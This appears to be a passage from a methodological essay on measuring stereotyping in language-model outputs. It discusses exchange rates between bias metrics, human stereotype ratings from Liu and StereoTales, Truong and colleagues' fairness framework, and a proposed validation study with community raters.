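One additional marked word raises the expected rating by $\beta_1$, as much as an increase of $\beta_1/\beta_2$ in distance does. Anyone who builds a composite score has to assume a value for this ratio. Suppose the ratings rise by 0.02 points per marked word and 4 points per unit of distance. One word is then equivalent to a distance of 0.005. Leaving out the constant, model A has an expected harm of 0.36 and model B has 0.66, so A is better.

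Units no longer affect the result. If the auditor measures sentiment from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, B's distance becomes 15, the estimated effect per unit falls from 4 to 0.04, and the expected harm is still 0.66.

Noise in the metrics is a bigger problem. If the two metrics are unrelated and half the variation in the distances is noise, the estimated effect of distance will be about half its true size. One marked word would then appear to be worth 0.01 of distance instead of 0.005. The auditor would need to collect enough text to make both metrics reliable, or estimate the noise and correct for it.

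The exchange rate also describes an association in the texts that people rated. Adding one marked word to a text won't necessarily make it 0.02 points more harmful, because models that use many marked words may have other faults that raters dislike.

### Rating how stereotypical a sentence is

Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, produced human ratings on a continuous scale. Benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs only label sentences as stereotypical or anti-stereotypical, and Liu argues that these labels can mislead when sentences from different pairs are compared. For example, the anti-stereotypical sentence in one pair is about a Black man who got suspended for fighting, while the stereotypical sentence in another is about a man called Micheal who drank a lot at the weekend.

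Liu scored 2,976 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs using best–worst scaling. Annotators saw four sentences at a time and picked the most and the least stereotypical. These two choices determine five of the six comparisons between the four sentences, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Annotators judged 8,799 sets of four, with each sentence appearing about 12 times, and an algorithm turned their answers into scores from −1 to 1.

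Choosing between sentences is easier than deciding whether one sentence deserves a 0.3 or a 0.4. But the choices show only relative differences. An annotator has to pick a most and a least stereotypical sentence even if all four are harmless or all four are appalling. The scale therefore has no point that separates acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Liu had also removed sentences with explicit racial discrimination or serious violence, so the scores don't cover the worst cases.

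The two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.90, but when Liu repeatedly split all the answers into two random halves, the average correlation between the halves was 0.73. The standard correction for using only half the data gives a reliability of about 0.84 for the full set. The scores are reasonably stable, but they reflect the views of only two people. The average score was higher for race and religion than for gender and profession, which might be due to the sentences or to what those two people found most striking.

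Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, then tried to predict Liu's scores from features of the language. They and Liu come closest to doing for single sentences what an auditor would need to do for metrics. They took 100 stereotypical sentences about race or gender from CrowS-Pairs and recorded features such as:

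- whether the sentence refers to a whole group or an individual, as in "women" and "she"
- whether the word for the group is negative, neutral or positive
- whether the sentence describes a lasting trait or a single event
- whether it offers an explanation for the behaviour.

A weighted sum of the features predicted Liu's scores with an average error of 0.05. Referring to a whole group had the largest effect.

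Whether this error is small depends on how much the scores vary. The published accuracy of Liu's prediction models implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the scale from −1 to 1. Görge and colleagues rescaled the scores before fitting their formula. If they used a scale from 0 to 1, always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.09, or less if the 100 sentences were more alike than the full set. The features appear to capture only part of the human judgment, as Görge and colleagues acknowledge.

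Neither set of scores can serve as a harm scale for the three metrics. Liu's annotators judged how stereotypical a sentence was, not how harmful it was. They also judged single sentences, whereas a marked word stands out only across many texts. Someone who reads one description of a resilient Black woman can't tell that the model describes nearly every Black woman that way.

### Disagreement about severity

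The raters in *StereoTales* judged associations across many stories. For example, they read that low-income characters had only a basic education more often than other characters did. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the association reinforced a harmful stereotype. An average of 7.9 people rated each association, which counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

Perceived harm had little to do with how strong an association was in the stories. The project's *StereoTales* web page lists the average rating for each harmful association beside its lift, which is how many times as often it occurred as chance would predict:

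| Association | Average harm rating | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural workers are illiterate | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| People from Oceania have a basic education | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| People with a high income are Jewish | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| People with a basic education are conservative | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Children are asexual | 3.3 | 116.7 |

These examples show that a metric based only on statistical strength can rank associations very differently from how people would. They are selected examples from associations that had already met the threshold for harm, so they can't show how harm and lift are related overall.

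The averages also show how much the raters disagreed. The association between living in the countryside and being retired counts as harmful, so at least half of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. Yet its average is 2.9, so the other raters averaged no more than 1.8. About a dozen of the 118 harmful associations have averages of 3.1 or lower. Only a bare majority judged these harmful, and a different group of eight people could easily have decided otherwise.

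The researchers balanced the 247 UK raters by gender but didn't choose them from the groups in the stories. Truong and colleagues warn that people in an affected group may judge severity differently from outsiders. They also note that stereotyping metrics often lack evidence that the groups concerned would find the flagged texts harmful.

Language models would be much cheaper raters than people. In *StereoTales*, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's. But the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. They also agreed with one another more than people did. A conversion between metrics based on the models' ratings would therefore give too much weight to gender and look more certain than it should.

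### Specifying the harm first

Before collecting ratings, researchers have to decide what they want people to rate. Truong and colleagues propose doing this with a principle called fair equality of chances. It requires specifying three things:

- the harm or benefit that the system produces
- the morally arbitrary factors, which shouldn't affect who receives it
- the morally decisive factors, which can justify a difference.

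A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors face the same distribution of harm, whatever their arbitrary factors:

$$F(b\mid s,d)=F(b\mid s',d)$$

Here $b$ is the harm or benefit, $s$ and $s'$ are two groups defined by arbitrary factors, and $d$ is a level of the decisive factors. For example, $b$ could be the sentiment of texts about an applicant, $s$ and $s'$ could be two racial groups, and $d$ could be a level of qualification.

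Sentiment distance fits this definition because a Wasserstein distance is zero exactly when two distributions are the same. But all three metrics treat every difference between groups as unjustified. Truong and colleagues question this for occupations, where the sentiment of a text may reflect real differences in pay, hours and working conditions. The distance of 0.13 between baker and accountant might then be partly justified. Truong and colleagues would also exclude marked words that reflect a real difference, such as medical terms that are more relevant to one group.

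The principle helps explain why two metrics disagree. Two auditors may have chosen different harms, or they may disagree about whether occupation is an arbitrary factor. However, the principle doesn't provide a way to convert scores from one metric to the other. The equation compares two groups on one kind of harm, so an auditor can use it to find that a model is unfair in both its word choice and its tone, but not to determine which is worse.

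Evaluators can't test for everything, so Truong and colleagues advise them to set priorities by how common a harm is, how severe it is and how it is distributed across groups. Suppose 60% of one model's texts contain a mild cliché, while 2% of another's contain a hostile remark. The second model does more harm only if a hostile remark is more than 30 times as bad as a cliché. The framework leaves that judgment of relative severity to evaluators and affected communities.

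### A feasible validation study

Researchers could estimate how to convert scores between the three metrics by computing all three on the same texts and asking several communities to rate those texts. They would first choose a use, such as a writing assistant for teenagers, and decide which differences between groups could be justified there. Thirty models could then each write 90 texts of about 100 words for each of ten groups and for a default group. The number and length of the texts must stay fixed because both affect the number of marked words.

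Raters would need to see several texts at once to notice a pattern. Each bundle could contain five texts by one model about one group, and raters could compare four bundles at a time, picking the most and least harmful. Thirty models and ten groups would give 300 combinations. If each combination appeared 12 times, as Liu's sentences did, a community would make 900 comparisons. The researchers could draw five different texts each time, so raters would see 60 of the 90 texts for each combination.

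Each comparison involves reading about 2,000 words and might take ten minutes. Each community would need to contribute about 150 hours, or an hour from each of 150 people. Four communities would require 600 people, more than twice as many as *StereoTales* recruited but still practical for a funded project. At least some of the communities should be groups that the texts portray. Comparisons measure only relative harm, so raters should also say whether each bundle would be acceptable for the chosen use.

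The researchers would then estimate the exchange rates separately for each community. Model A and model B tie when one marked word is worth about 0.012 of distance. If one community's rate is 0.004 and another's is 0.03, the first would prefer A and the second B. Averaging the two rates would hide this disagreement, so the researchers should report both. If the margin of error around a community's rate includes 0.012, they can't tell which model that community considers worse.

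Testing the exchange rates on models not used to estimate them would show whether the rates are useful. The researchers could leave out one company's models, estimate the rates from the rest, predict how raters would rank the omitted models, and repeat this for each company. They should compare these predictions with those from each metric alone. If marked words and sentiment distance together predict the ratings no better than marked words alone, the exchange rate adds nothing. If none of the metrics predicts the ratings well, auditors would do better to use the ratings themselves.

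The rates would also go out of date. The publishers of the SAT and ACT had to produce new tables after the SAT changed in 2016, and a new sentiment classifier or a different number of texts per group would require new estimates. Raters' standards can shift too. Exam boards have new raters score some old answers to see whether they are stricter or more lenient than earlier raters. Researchers could do the same by including some bundles from the original study in every later round.
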